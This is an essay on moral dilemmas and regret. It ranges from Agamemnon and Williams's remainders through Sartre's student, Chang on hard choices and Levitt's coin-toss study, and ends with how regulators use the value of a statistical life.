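Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, also thinks that Williams failed to explain when a defeated reason is still binding. In the usual example, from the philosopher David Ross, someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across the victim of a serious accident on the way and rightly stops to help. Ross and others conclude that the promise is no longer binding, so there is nothing to regret. Fives replies that a reason can be defeated without being cancelled. If a killer comes to the door and only a lie will prevent a murder, the requirement to be truthful is cancelled and the liar has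 nothing to feel bad about. If someone has good reason to lie to a person who deserves the truth, the requirement is defeated but still binding.

Fives gives no general test for telling these cases apart, though his examples suggest one. A claim survives its defeat if the person who holds it has neither waived it nor forfeited it. The friend who is waiting has done neither, and nor has Iphigenia. (In a later play by Euripides she consents to die, which might make a difference.)

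### Two oughts and a contradiction

Some philosophers think that logic rules out conflicts like Agamemnon's. Applied to Aulis, the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* runs as follows:

1. Agamemnon ought to spare Iphigenia.
2. Agamemnon ought to sail to Troy.
3. He cannot do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both A and B.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.

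By premises 1, 2 and 4, Agamemnon ought to do both. By premise 5, he can do both, which contradicts premise 3. In symbols, with O for "ought" and C for "can", O(A) and O(B) imply O(A & B) by premise 4, and O(A & B) implies C(A & B) by premise 5, but at Aulis ¬C(A & B) is true by premise 3.

Williams rejected premise 4, which he called the agglomeration principle, whereas opponents of moral dilemmas conclude that premise 1 or premise 2 must be false. Williams kept "ought implies can" but applied it to each obligation separately. Agamemnon could have met either obligation, by sparing his daughter or by sailing, though he could not meet both. Other evaluations also do not combine. For example, it may be sensible to accept either of two full-time jobs, but not both.

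If someone ought to feed the dog and ought to lock the door, surely she ought to do both, but we cannot infer this if we give up premise 4 entirely. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, therefore finds Williams's solution too crude and proposes that obligations combine only when "ought implies can" allows it. This keeps the inference about the dog and the door and still blocks the contradiction at Aulis.

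Neither solution is enough, because a contradiction can also be derived without agglomeration. Agamemnon cannot both sail and spare Iphigenia. Suppose that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Then Agamemnon, who ought to sail, ought *not* to spare her. If no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, premise 1 is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these principles are harder to deny than the ones Williams discussed. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that obligation extends to everything an act necessarily involves. For example, a traveller ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten. He can do so only if somebody has beaten the man, but it does not follow that somebody ought to have beaten him. This seems a weak defence of Agamemnon's dilemma, because an opponent can restrict the principle to what the agent himself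 will do, which excludes the beating.

There are therefore good reasons to doubt that Agamemnon ought, all things considered, to do each of two incompatible things. A remainder can exist even if that view is false. The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished an "ought" that reports an obligation from an "ought" that picks out the best thing to do. Obligations can conflict, because a person can make two promises or hold two offices, but verdicts about what is best cannot conflict in this way. Someone who accepts this distinction can consistently hold that sailing was the best thing to do and that Agamemnon still had an obligation to his daughter.

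### What the lorry driver feels

In a later essay, *Moral Luck*, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone may wish that the accident had not happened, but the driver regrets something that *he* did. Williams called this agent-regret, which is regret about one's own past action, with the thought that one might have acted otherwise. Other people will feel sorry for the driver and tell him that he was not to blame, but they would be uneasy if he agreed too quickly. In a passage quoted by the legal scholar Voyiakis, Williams observes that even as they console him, they assume "there is something special about his relation to the happening".

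Agent-regret is a feeling, while a remainder is a claim that survives a conflict, and either can occur without the other. The driver feels agent-regret, but there is no remainder because he never decided against the child. A callous commander might justifiably sacrifice someone and feel nothing, though the victim's claim would still have force. Williams thought that a person could sincerely feel agent-regret about an act without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted differently. In machine learning, by contrast, "regret" is a numerical shortfall from the best available result, so it is zero if the best option was chosen.

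Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling makes sense. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, uses the example of a driver who was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed, so that nothing in his conduct could justify self-reproach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar accident, in which a boy on a sled slides under the car of a careful driver named Bill. It suggests that people who cause great harm cannot turn guilt on or off according to how responsible they are, because human emotions are not that finely tuned. On that explanation, Bill's guilt is understandable but is not evidence of what he owes.

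### Agamemnon after the decision

Martha Nussbaum argues in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) that part of Agamemnon's fault lies in how he feels once he has decided. She holds that he came to Aulis without personal guilt, in a just war that Zeus had commanded. In a passage quoted in Chappell's *Agamemnon at Aulis* (2023), she adds that if he defies Artemis, everyone will die, including his daughter Iphigenia. Killing her is therefore arguably the better of two terrible options.

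On Nussbaum's reading, the Chorus can accept Agamemnon's choice and still condemn him. Before deciding, he recognises that both options are dreadful. Afterwards he seems to reason that because the sacrifice is the right choice, it is a good thing to do, and he is free to want it wholeheartedly. He treats Iphigenia like a sacrificial animal. A better man might have given the same order, but with grief and revulsion. Nussbaum has since applied a similar idea to public policy in her criticism of cost-benefit analysis.

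If Agamemnon could kill Iphigenia only by ceasing to see her as his daughter, that was a further loss, and he should have minded it. Perhaps no father could kill his child calmly, and the frenzy may have made the act possible, but that would only explain his state of mind.

Nussbaum took "necessity" in the play to mean the necessity of choosing between two wrongs. Williams disagreed. He pointed out that Agamemnon puts on "the harness of necessity" only after he has decided, and concluded that Agamemnon recognises that he must kill Iphigenia. Fives thinks this dismisses Nussbaum too quickly, since Agamemnon has already asked "Pain both ways and what is worse?" The two kinds of necessity are compatible. Agamemnon may have had to kill her, given everything at stake, and also have been unable to avoid wronging somebody.

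Chappell thinks Williams chose a bad example. A modern reader can say that Agamemnon had no obligation to burn Troy and enslave its people, or to obey Calchas. That leaves only his obligation to his daughter, so there is no conflict of obligations. Chappell also thinks scholars are too sympathetic to Agamemnon. Homer and Aeschylus both portray him as arrogant and foolish, and she reads the scene at Aulis as a stage in the corruption of his character.

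If Chappell is right about the obligations, the killing was not justified, and Agamemnon should feel ordinary guilt for murder. The case would then have no remainder, because a remainder is what survives a justified choice. But Nussbaum's point about feelings does not depend on Agamemnon. In an example by Edmund Santurri, an army medic without enough anaesthetic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life. She does nothing wrong, yet we would be horrified if she enjoyed it, or if she thought the soldier's pain no longer mattered because the operation was necessary.

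### Apology, repair and prevention

The person who stopped to help the accident victim ought to call the friend and explain, and probably also apologise and make up for the wasted evening if she can. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. If the promise had lapsed, it would be hard to see why the friend in particular should get an apology.

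Such behaviour does not show that she acted wrongly. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that a justified breach of an obligation can leave a duty to explain, apologise or compensate, but denies that this makes the situation a genuine dilemma unless there are also grounds for blame or guilt. Such behaviour also does not always show that a claim has survived. The philosopher Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach will probably talk to Belinda afterwards, encourage her and suggest how she could improve, but this is only decency, because Belinda had no claim to the place. We can infer a remainder only when the person who lost out would have grounds for complaint if nobody explained or made amends.

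A remainder also gives people a reason to prevent the next conflict. The American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus made this point in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), while answering the charge that principles which lead to dilemmas must be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "help people in danger" are consistent by this definition, because there could be a world in which keeping a promise never prevented a rescue.

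This seems poor comfort to someone who faces a conflict in the actual world. A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and be honest with the court, and these duties conflict when the client lies under oath. It hardly helps her that there is a possible world in which no client lies. But if a conflict depends on circumstances, people can often change them. Marcus therefore thought that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to reduce conflicts. The lawyer could tell clients, before they confide in her, what she would do if they committed perjury.

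People can go too far in trying to prevent conflicts between their commitments. Nussbaum observes that one obvious way to avoid them is to refuse to care about anything that might make incompatible demands. Agamemnon would have had no dilemma if he had never had a daughter, but few parents would choose not to have had children to avoid such a dilemma.

The case for preventing dilemmas also probably doesn't depend on remainders. Suppose two swimmers are in trouble at once, and the beach's only lifeguard can reach just one of them. The council has good reason to hire a second lifeguard because one death is worse than none, even if the swimmer who drowned had no claim that remained after the lifeguard's decision. Anyone who compares outcomes would want to avoid situations in which all the options are bad. Marcus's principle is a good one, but people who deny that there are remainders can accept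 it too.

### How much a guilty feeling proves

Williams and Marcus are the best-known defenders of the argument that feelings of guilt show there are moral dilemmas. Applied to Agamemnon, the argument is that he would rightly feel guilty whether he killed Iphigenia or abandoned the expedition. Since guilt is appropriate only if someone has done wrong, he would do wrong either way.

The argument is convincing only if the right feeling is guilt, which involves believing that one has acted wrongly, rather than regret, which doesn't. Santurri's medic may regret the soldier's pain as intensely as anyone feels guilt. Anyone who insists that Agamemnon ought to feel guilt in particular is already assuming that he did wrong. Foot similarly objected that feeling guilty does not show that the belief behind the guilt is true. People can feel guilty about giving away a dead relative's belongings, for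 instance, while knowing that there is nothing wrong with it.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare offered an explanation for why the feeling is so common, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises, because they rarely have the time or impartiality to work out all the consequences. At the critical level, they work out what would be best and choose which principles to live by. Everyday principles are effective only if people are strongly attached to them, and someone strongly attached to keeping promises will feel bad about breaking one even when it is right to do so. Hare imagines a father who has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river in Oxford when an old friend arrives from Australia for a single afternoon. If he shows his friend around instead, he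 will feel guilty, and Hare thinks it is good that he is the kind of person who would. His guilt does not show that the children still had a claim on him after he decided.

Hare can also explain the apology, which helps the children to trust their father next time. But a father who apologised only for that reason would seem to have missed the point, which is that he let them down. If he were never going to make another promise, and could take a pill that removed his guilt and had no other effect, Hare's account would give him no obvious reason to refuse it. Many people would still think that he owed his children something before he felt better, though Hare could reply that this reaction is just the same useful habit, carried over to a case where it is no longer useful.

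I don't think either side can settle this by citing examples, because they disagree about how far to trust people's reactions to the examples. Hare does show that guilt and apology are compatible with a complete ranking. He thought critical thinking could in principle establish which option was best, but still expected decent people to feel bad about what they gave up.

### Regret when pleasure is the only good

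Some pluralists try to show that regret can be justified only if there are several kinds of good. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream instead of one cannot sensibly regret missing the single scoop, because the two scoops contain everything it had to offer. These pluralists argue that the same should hold whenever the greater and the lesser good are of the same kind. So if it is rational to regret missing the lesser good, that good must offer something the greater one does not.

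Hurka (1996) rejects this argument. (He had no stake in defending monism, since a commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service describes him as a moderate pluralist.) He holds that the lesser good need only be a different *instance* of good, and gives three kinds of example in which pleasure could be the only good:

- a greater pleasure for one person instead of a lesser pleasure for another;
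- a greater pleasure at one time instead of a lesser pleasure at another;
- a greater pleasure that feels one way, such as eating bagels, instead of a lesser pleasure that feels another way, such as discussing philosophy.

The lesser pleasure in each of these cases is not part of the greater one in the way that a single scoop is part of two. Hurka thinks that attitudes should be proportional to value. If neither of two goods exists yet, it is fitting to want both, but to want the greater one more. After choosing the greater, it is fitting to be pleased about it and still wish, less strongly, that the other had existed too. None of this requires the goods to be of different kinds.

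Stocker (1996) accepts that regret is rational in such cases but thinks they involve plural values after all. Suppose an act can give one person 10 units of pleasure or another person 5. It is right to choose the 10, and also reasonable to regret that the other person went without. Stocker explains this regret by arguing that each person matters separately. In his contrasting example, someone who sees the film *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street has no reason to regret missing it at 83rd Street, where it would have given exactly the same pleasure. He also warns that a theorist can make any view look monistic by hiding the differences in the rule that leads from good outcomes to right actions, for example by giving more weight to the pleasure of one's own child.

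Hurka replies that a theory is monistic if it has a single explanation of why all good things are good. If pleasure is what makes every good thing good, it is one value, no matter how many people enjoy it. He accuses Stocker of begging the question by assuming that any theory that allows regret is pluralistic. Hooker (1996) thought Hurka's article was conclusive.

The cinema example is still a problem for Hurka. If a different instance of pleasure is enough for regret, he needs to explain why a difference of person or time counts but a difference of street does not. The natural answer is that people care who gets a pleasure, and perhaps when, but not which street it happens on. Stocker would say that this is what he means by plural values. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about what to count as one value.

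Regret is no evidence that options cannot be ranked, whether or not it proves that there are several values. If pleasure is the only value, ten units are better than five, and anyone who knows the amounts can rank the options. Several values could still have a common measure, just as the different events of the decathlon are all scored in points.

### Remainders and rankings come apart

Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one scoop of chocolate may feel that she has missed something, even if she clearly prefers the vanilla, because no amount of vanilla tastes of chocolate. James Griffin calls this irreplaceability and warns that people can mistake it for incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his warning.

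The same distinction answers the argument about Iphigenia. "Nothing made up for her death" could mean that no benefit was great enough to justify it, or that no benefit gave back what was lost. If Nussbaum is right that Iphigenia would have died anyway, the first claim may be false, but the second is obviously true. An exchange rate would provide compensation only in the first sense, which is all a ranking needs. A bereaved family can accept an insurance payment as fair without thinking that it replaces the person who died.

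Another often-cited case is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her loss could hardly be greater, but she has the same reason to save each child, so different kinds of value don't conflict. The options may be equally bad, but I'm not sure they are. If one child had a slightly better chance of surviving the camp, that probably wouldn't settle the choice, which by the small-improvement argument suggests that the options were never exactly equal. A clearer example is a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning strangers and would choose whichever had the better chance. When their chances are the same, the options are equal, but there is still someone she did not save.

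A large remainder is possible however the options compare, and so is a negligible one:

| How the options compare | Large remainder | Little or no remainder |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Amputating a leg without enough anaesthetic to save the soldier's life | Taking two scoops of vanilla instead of one |
| They are equal | Saving one of two drowning strangers | Seeing the same film at one of two cinemas |
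| Neither is better and they are not equal | Ashraf's choice between Nineveh and a thousand lives, as Sen judges it | Choosing between two cities for a holiday |

Suppose a traveller is choosing between Lisbon and Kraków for a week's holiday. Neither seems better, and a ten-euro discount on a Lisbon hotel would not make Lisbon the better choice. By the small-improvement argument, the two are incommensurable. But if she picks Lisbon, she will feel at most a little wistful about Kraków, since she has wronged nobody and can go there next year.

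Now suppose that her mother was born in Kraków and will be too ill to travel after this summer, and that the daughter has promised to take her there one last time. Then the daughter's brother has a serious accident in Lisbon, and nobody else can look after him. She clearly ought to go to Lisbon. Her options are much easier to rank than when she was only choosing a holiday, but she will have far more to answer for when she tells her mother.

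## Sartre's student and how people decide when neither option is better

Unlike the daughter who promised her mother a trip to Kraków, the pupil Sartre (1946) describes in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* did not know what he ought to do. He lived in France during the German occupation and wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the offensive of 1940. But his mother had fallen out with his father, who was half inclined to collaborate, and she had only her son to live for. If he left, and perhaps died, she would be in despair.

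Whatever the student did for his mother would certainly help her. The war mattered to a whole nation, but he might never get past a Spanish camp on the way to England, or might spend the war filling in forms in an office.

### Why no doctrine settled it

Sartre considers whether Christian doctrine or Kant's ethics could have settled the student's choice. Christian doctrine requires people to love their neighbour and take the harder road, but it doesn't specify whether a mother or a fellow patriot comes first, or which road is harder. Kant's ethics requires people to treat others as ends and not as means. The student risked treating the soldiers who fought for him as means if he stayed, and his mother as means if he went.

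The student proposed to trust his feelings and stay with his mother if he loved her enough to give up everything else. Sartre answered that only staying would prove the student's love was that strong, so the student could not consult it beforehand. If he stayed and then cited his love as the reason, he would be arguing in a circle. Taking advice would not help either, because anyone choosing whether to ask a priest in the Resistance or a priest who collaborates already knows roughly what each will say. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

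This survey of doctrines proves less than Sartre thought. Kant prohibited treating people *merely* as means, and a son who looks after his mother is not merely using the soldiers. Kant's principle probably does give an answer, which is that both options are permitted, although the student wanted to be told which to choose. Sartre also leaves out theories that compare outcomes. A utilitarian would ask how much one more volunteer would help to free France, and weigh that against the mother's despair. The student couldn't know how much he would help, but that doesn't show that there was no correct answer.

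The small-improvement argument gives Sartre's view better support. Suppose the student had learned that the wait in Spain would be a month shorter than he feared. That would have made going to England a better option than before, but he would probably have been just as torn. As with careers, this could also be because he didn't know which option was better. If Sartre was right that neither was, the student still had to do something, and philosophers disagree about what a good decision would involve.

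### Taylor's objection

Sartre thought the student found it hard to decide because there is no God, and so nothing is good or bad before people choose. He compared moral choice to painting, because nothing settles what picture an artist ought to paint until he has painted it.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that this explanation removes the dilemma it is meant to explain. The student is in a dilemma because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, whether he likes it or not. If his choices created those claims, he could escape by deciding that one of them no longer counted. He could also make buying an ice cream an agonising dilemma simply by choosing to.

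Sartre denied that free choice was mere caprice, because people choose in situations they can't opt out of, and refusing to choose is also a choice. The student could not decide to have no mother, for example. But a man who cared nothing for his mother would be in the same situation, and Sartre could say only that he had chosen differently, whereas Taylor can say that he is ignoring his mother's claim on him.

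Taylor's objection seems right, but it still leaves something for the student to decide. The claims on him may come before his choice, which would then settle only what they leave open. This view also avoids an awkward consequence of Sartre's. Sartre said that what we choose is always the better option, and that nothing can be better for us unless it is better for everyone. If two students in the same position chose differently, each option would then be better than the other.

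### Picking, willing and committing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing an option, which involves a reason to prefer it, from picking one without such a reason. A shopper who wants soup and finds a shelf of identical tins picks one. She is indifferent between them but would rather have any of them than none.

The student could also just pick, but he isn't indifferent in the way the shopper is. Although a small discount on one tin would settle her choice, a shorter wait in Spain would not settle his. He could also explain his choice better. The shopper can say only that she had to take one of the tins, whereas the student could say that he stayed because his mother needed him, which is a good reason even though he also had a good reason to go.

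Joseph Raz's view fits this difference. He thinks reasons often make an option eligible without requiring anyone to take it. If the student has good reasons for both options, either choice is justified, and his will settles which reason he acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the idea that incommensurability lets people exercise their will instead of responding to reasons like automatons. Raz's view requires no unusual facts about value, but it doesn't obviously give the student a reason to stick to his decision. If both options remain eligible, he could set out for England, turn back at the Spanish border and set out again, helping neither his mother nor France.

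Chang thinks commitments solve this problem. She distinguishes given reasons, which people find already there, from will-based reasons, which they create "in virtue of some act of the will". People can create reasons only when their given reasons have run out, as happens when two options are on a par. If the student commits himself to his mother, her needs become a stronger reason *for him*, and he has most reason to stay if the question comes up again. Her view keeps both some of Sartre's idea that people make themselves by choosing and Taylor's point that the mother's claim existed beforehand.

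John Broome explains why people persist with a choice without appealing to new reasons. In his view, someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also chosen it over any worse musical career. He can still change his mind without being irrational, provided he disowns the earlier decision. Similarly, the student could turn back at the border if he now rejected his decision to leave. His state would be puzzling only if he endorsed both decisions at once.

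### Whether anyone can will a reason into being

A common worry is that if deciding to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could make any foolish plan sensible by adopting it. But under Chang's restriction, the student could not make it right to steal his mother's savings by committing to the theft, because his given reasons already rule it out.

It is harder to explain why he should commit himself to his mother rather than the army. If he has a decisive reason to do so, his given reasons had not run out. If he doesn't, his commitment looks as arbitrary as picking a tin of soup, and it is unclear how an arbitrary act could strengthen his reasons. Sartre's circle may also return, because the student can't justify staying by citing a commitment that is itself the decision to stay.

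Chang could reply that a commitment, like a promise, can justify later choices without justifying itself. Someone may have no reason to offer to meet a friend on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, but after promising Tuesday she has a reason to turn up then. The comparison helps, but a promise also gives somebody else a claim. Suppose the student decides one night to stay with his mother and tells nobody. By morning nothing has changed for her or for France. Chang has to say that he now has more reason to stay than he had the day before, while Broome can say that he simply has a plan.

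Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, sets out what follows if reasons depend on desires, as Bernard Williams thought. In a hard choice, the student desires neither option more, but he doesn't desire them equally either. If he can resolve the choice only by gaining more reason for one option, he must come to desire that option more, which people usually can't do at will. So on Williams's view, a commitment could create the reasons Chang describes only if it changed what the student wanted. Psychologists can test whether choices change what people want.

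### Chang's case against the coin

The student might have tossed a coin. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, an essay on how decision-making machines should handle hard choices, argues that this is never "intrinsically" permissible when two options are on a par. She means that the relation between the options never permits it, though there may be other grounds for tossing a coin, such as saving time. She thinks coins are always intrinsically permissible in three other situations:

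- If people don't know enough about the options, it is as if they were choosing between two black boxes.
- If the options are incomparable, they are outside the scope of rational choice.
- If the difficulty comes from a vague word, people may make the word more precise in whichever way they like.

Chang's reasons depend on her explanation of why some choices are hard. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) rejects ignorance and vagueness as explanations on much the same grounds as before, but replaces the coffee and tea example with a patient's choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang, 2012) adds that only a comparison between options can justify choosing one of them. If the options were incomparable, people who agonise over them would be badly mistaken about what they are doing.

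On this view, options on a par differ in value, and people can respond to the difference by committing themselves to one of them. Someone who tosses a coin instead ignores that difference.

Chang relies partly on our reluctance to toss coins as evidence against the vagueness explanation. Someone who doesn't share that reluctance will be less inclined to believe in parity, and so has less reason to accept her rule. The rule also seems wrong for minor choices. The traveller who was deciding between Lisbon and Kraków, before she made any promise, could surely have tossed a coin. Chang can answer that a holiday isn't worth more of the traveller's time, which is an extrinsic reason. That is fair, but it makes the rule much less strict than "never" suggests.

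The student also doesn't know whether he would ever reach England. Chang accepts that people who face hard choices usually don't know something relevant. Her rules always permit a coin toss under uncertainty but never between options on a par, so she needs to say which rule applies when the options are on a par and the person choosing is also uncertain.

If both options are permissible, a coin toss can't lead the student to a wrong one, so the fault in using it must lie in how he decides. A son who tossed a coin and then drifted along with the result would seem not to take his mother seriously. But he could also toss the coin, get "stay" and devote himself to her completely, and it is hard to see what Chang could find missing in that case. Her argument is more convincing as an objection to replacing commitment with a coin toss than as an objection to coin tosses.

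### Whether incommensurability makes choices hard

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou questions this debate's assumption that choices between incommensurable options are hard in a way that other choices aren't. The natural explanation for this special difficulty is that people can't do justice to each good simply by factoring its value into their decision. Andreou argues that, to the extent that this is a problem, it can also arise when one option is better, because of what Griffin calls irreplaceability.

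Andreou also thinks that people can sometimes overcome the problem by choosing well over time. Someone who can't decide between berry pie and chocolate cake can have the pie today and the cake next week. The student could not do this as easily, though he might have looked after his mother for a year and then tried to join the army. If Andreou is right, the anguish of a choice is poor evidence of how the options compare, which weakens Chang's argument from what hard choices are like.

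### Twenty thousand coin tosses

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports an experiment in which thousands of people who were struggling with a serious decision used a coin toss to help them decide. Levitt, the economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, recruited them mainly through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, other websites and the press. On the experiment's website, they chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom he could survey separately.

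The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. After two months, about 63% of those who answered had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% Levitt would expect if the coin had no influence. The coin had much less effect on decisions that independent raters considered important.

At six months, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who had not. But they also differed in other ways, such as being younger and less likely to be married, so Levitt compared people by how their coin toss had landed, which was random. Those whose toss favoured an important change were about 0.24 points happier than those whose toss went against it, but only 11.2 percentage points more of them had made one. If the toss affected happiness only by getting people to change,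 changing raised happiness by about 0.24 divided by 0.112, or 2.15 points.

| Type of decision | Time after the toss | Increase in changes when the coin said "change" | Estimated effect of changing on happiness (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | Two months | 11.1 percentage points | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Important | Six months | 11.2 percentage points | 2.15 (0.65) |
| Less important | Two months | 36.4 percentage points | −0.07 (0.12) |
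| Less important | Six months | 29.5 percentage points | −0.08 (0.19) |

An effect of two points is very large, and there are reasons for caution. Dividing by 0.112 makes any error in the comparison about nine times bigger. The coin could have introduced such an error by affecting happiness directly, for example by disappointing people who had hoped for permission to leave. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, is hard to take literally. The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and many never answered the later surveys. Levitt used the friends' answers to check whether happy people who had been told to change were especially likely to reply, and found no sign of this for important decisions.

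Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends that anyone who can't decide "choose the action that represents a change". That rule would presumably have sent Sartre's student to England. But Levitt measured only the happiness of the people who tossed the coin, not that of any partners they left, and the student was more worried about his mother's happiness than his own.

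The results give some support to the view that ignorance makes choices hard. If changing made people two points happier on average, one option was often better for them in at least that respect, and they hadn't realised it. This doesn't show that it was better overall, because a job or a marriage involves more than one person's happiness six months later. The estimate also applies only to people whom the coin swayed. Some of them may have faced incommensurable options, but others may have known for months that they should leave and wanted a push.

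Among participants whom the coin swayed on important questions, those who made a change were much more likely than those who didn't to say two months later that they had decided correctly. These good results don't refute Chang either, since they don't show that a coin was a proper way to decide.

### Liking what one has chosen

People might approve of their decisions afterwards because choosing an option makes them like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 female students to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. The chosen appliance's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall, which psychologists call spreading. The usual explanation is that rejecting something attractive is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by persuading themselves that they chose well.

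Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, challenged this interpretation half a century later. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what someone already preferred. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for a kettle and 5 for a toaster, but one day she rates both at 5. Asked to choose between them, she takes the kettle. When she rates them again, her most likely answers are 6 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by a point, although her preferences have not changed.

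A better test compares people who rate, choose and rate again with people who rate twice and only then choose. Any spreading in the second group must come from preferences they already had, because they gave both ratings before choosing. Only the *extra* spreading in the first group could be an effect of choosing.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by breaking the link between choices and existing preferences. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which participants believed they had made choices that the experimenters had actually fixed in advance. These choices could not reflect what anyone already liked, but the ratings still spread. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used people's real choices in a different design and also found evidence of a change. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes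 preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies without the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Chen and Risen were right about the traditional method, but the effect it was supposed to measure seems to be real.

This could explain why people stick to decisions between incommensurable options. If the student stayed with his mother, he might come to care more about staying, and on Williams's view of reasons he would then have more reason to stay. Sartre similarly said that "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does". But the participants in Sharot's experiment did not commit themselves to anything, or even make the choices that affected their ratings. Their preferences changed because of what they believed they had chosen, which is different from deliberately creating a reason. The student would probably also have come to prefer England if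 he had gone there, so neither preference could show that he had chosen the better option.

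## The price of a saved life in safety regulation

Unlike Sartre's student, who made one decision about people he knew, government agencies that write safety rules have to choose year after year between money and the lives of people nobody can identify in advance. A stronger car roof or a cleaner power plant prevents some deaths, but somebody has to pay for it. American agencies weigh the two using the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they count as a benefit for each death they expect a rule to prevent. This is an exchange rate between money and lives, and many critics think no such rate could be correct.

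### From a wage to a price

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, or accept for a small increase. The name is misleading, because the figure does not estimate what a particular person's life is worth. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives the example of people who would pay $10 on average to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would pay $1 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

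Many estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs on a building site need the same skills and hours, but one pays $1,420 a year more and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. Then:

wage premium ÷ added risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million

If 10,000 people take the riskier job, their employers pay an extra $14.2 million a year and one more worker can be expected to die. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare large numbers of workers and estimate how much pay rises with risk after allowing for differences such as education and experience. They also study what people spend on safer cars and bicycle helmets, and use surveys to ask what people would pay to reduce a risk.

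The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. A road-safety rule that prevented 20 deaths a year would therefore count as a benefit of $284 million a year. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects only higher prices and real incomes.

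The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. According to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, the agency adjusts this figure for inflation and income but has not updated it with new research since 1997. Inflation alone would bring it to nearly $12 million in 2025. The figure rests on 17 wage studies and five surveys, all dating from 1974 to 1991 (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023, *Revisiting EPA's VSL*).

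Estimates also vary widely. EPA (2024) describes an earlier interim figure of $5.5 million, which the agency based on a range of $1 million to $10 million from two reviews of the research. Some of this variation must be measurement error, and some arises because richer people can pay more for safety. But some workers may have no exact rate at which they would trade safety for pay. A builder might refuse a riskier job for an extra $500 a year, accept it for $5,000, and think it neither better nor worse than his current job for any amount in between. He will still either take the job or turn it down, and his decision will go into the average. Economists can therefore calculate a precise figure from wages even if no worker has a precise rate.

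The figure also applies only to small risks. A builder who accepts $1,420 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not usually accept $14.2 million to be killed. This limit does not rule out using the figure for most safety rules, because they change each person's risk only slightly.

### A month away from a spouse

Joseph Raz imagined someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the refusal to compare helps make the good what it is.

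Raz does not think companionship is worth more than any amount of money. If it were, anyone who gave up a relationship for money would be acting against reason. He thinks such people have chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling in many ways but leaves them incapable of companionship.

But people do spend months away from their spouses for pay. A ship's engineer might take a contract that keeps her at sea for a month without insulting her husband. She would probably still be offended if a stranger offered her the same sum to stay away from her husband for a month. Since the money and the separation are the same in both cases, she must be objecting to what the stranger's offer means. This supports Raz's claim that such choices have symbolic significance, but it makes his example a poor guide to safety rules. A highway agency that compares the cost of a crash barrier with the deaths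 it would prevent is not offering to buy anyone's life, and it has no friendship with drivers that the comparison could damage.

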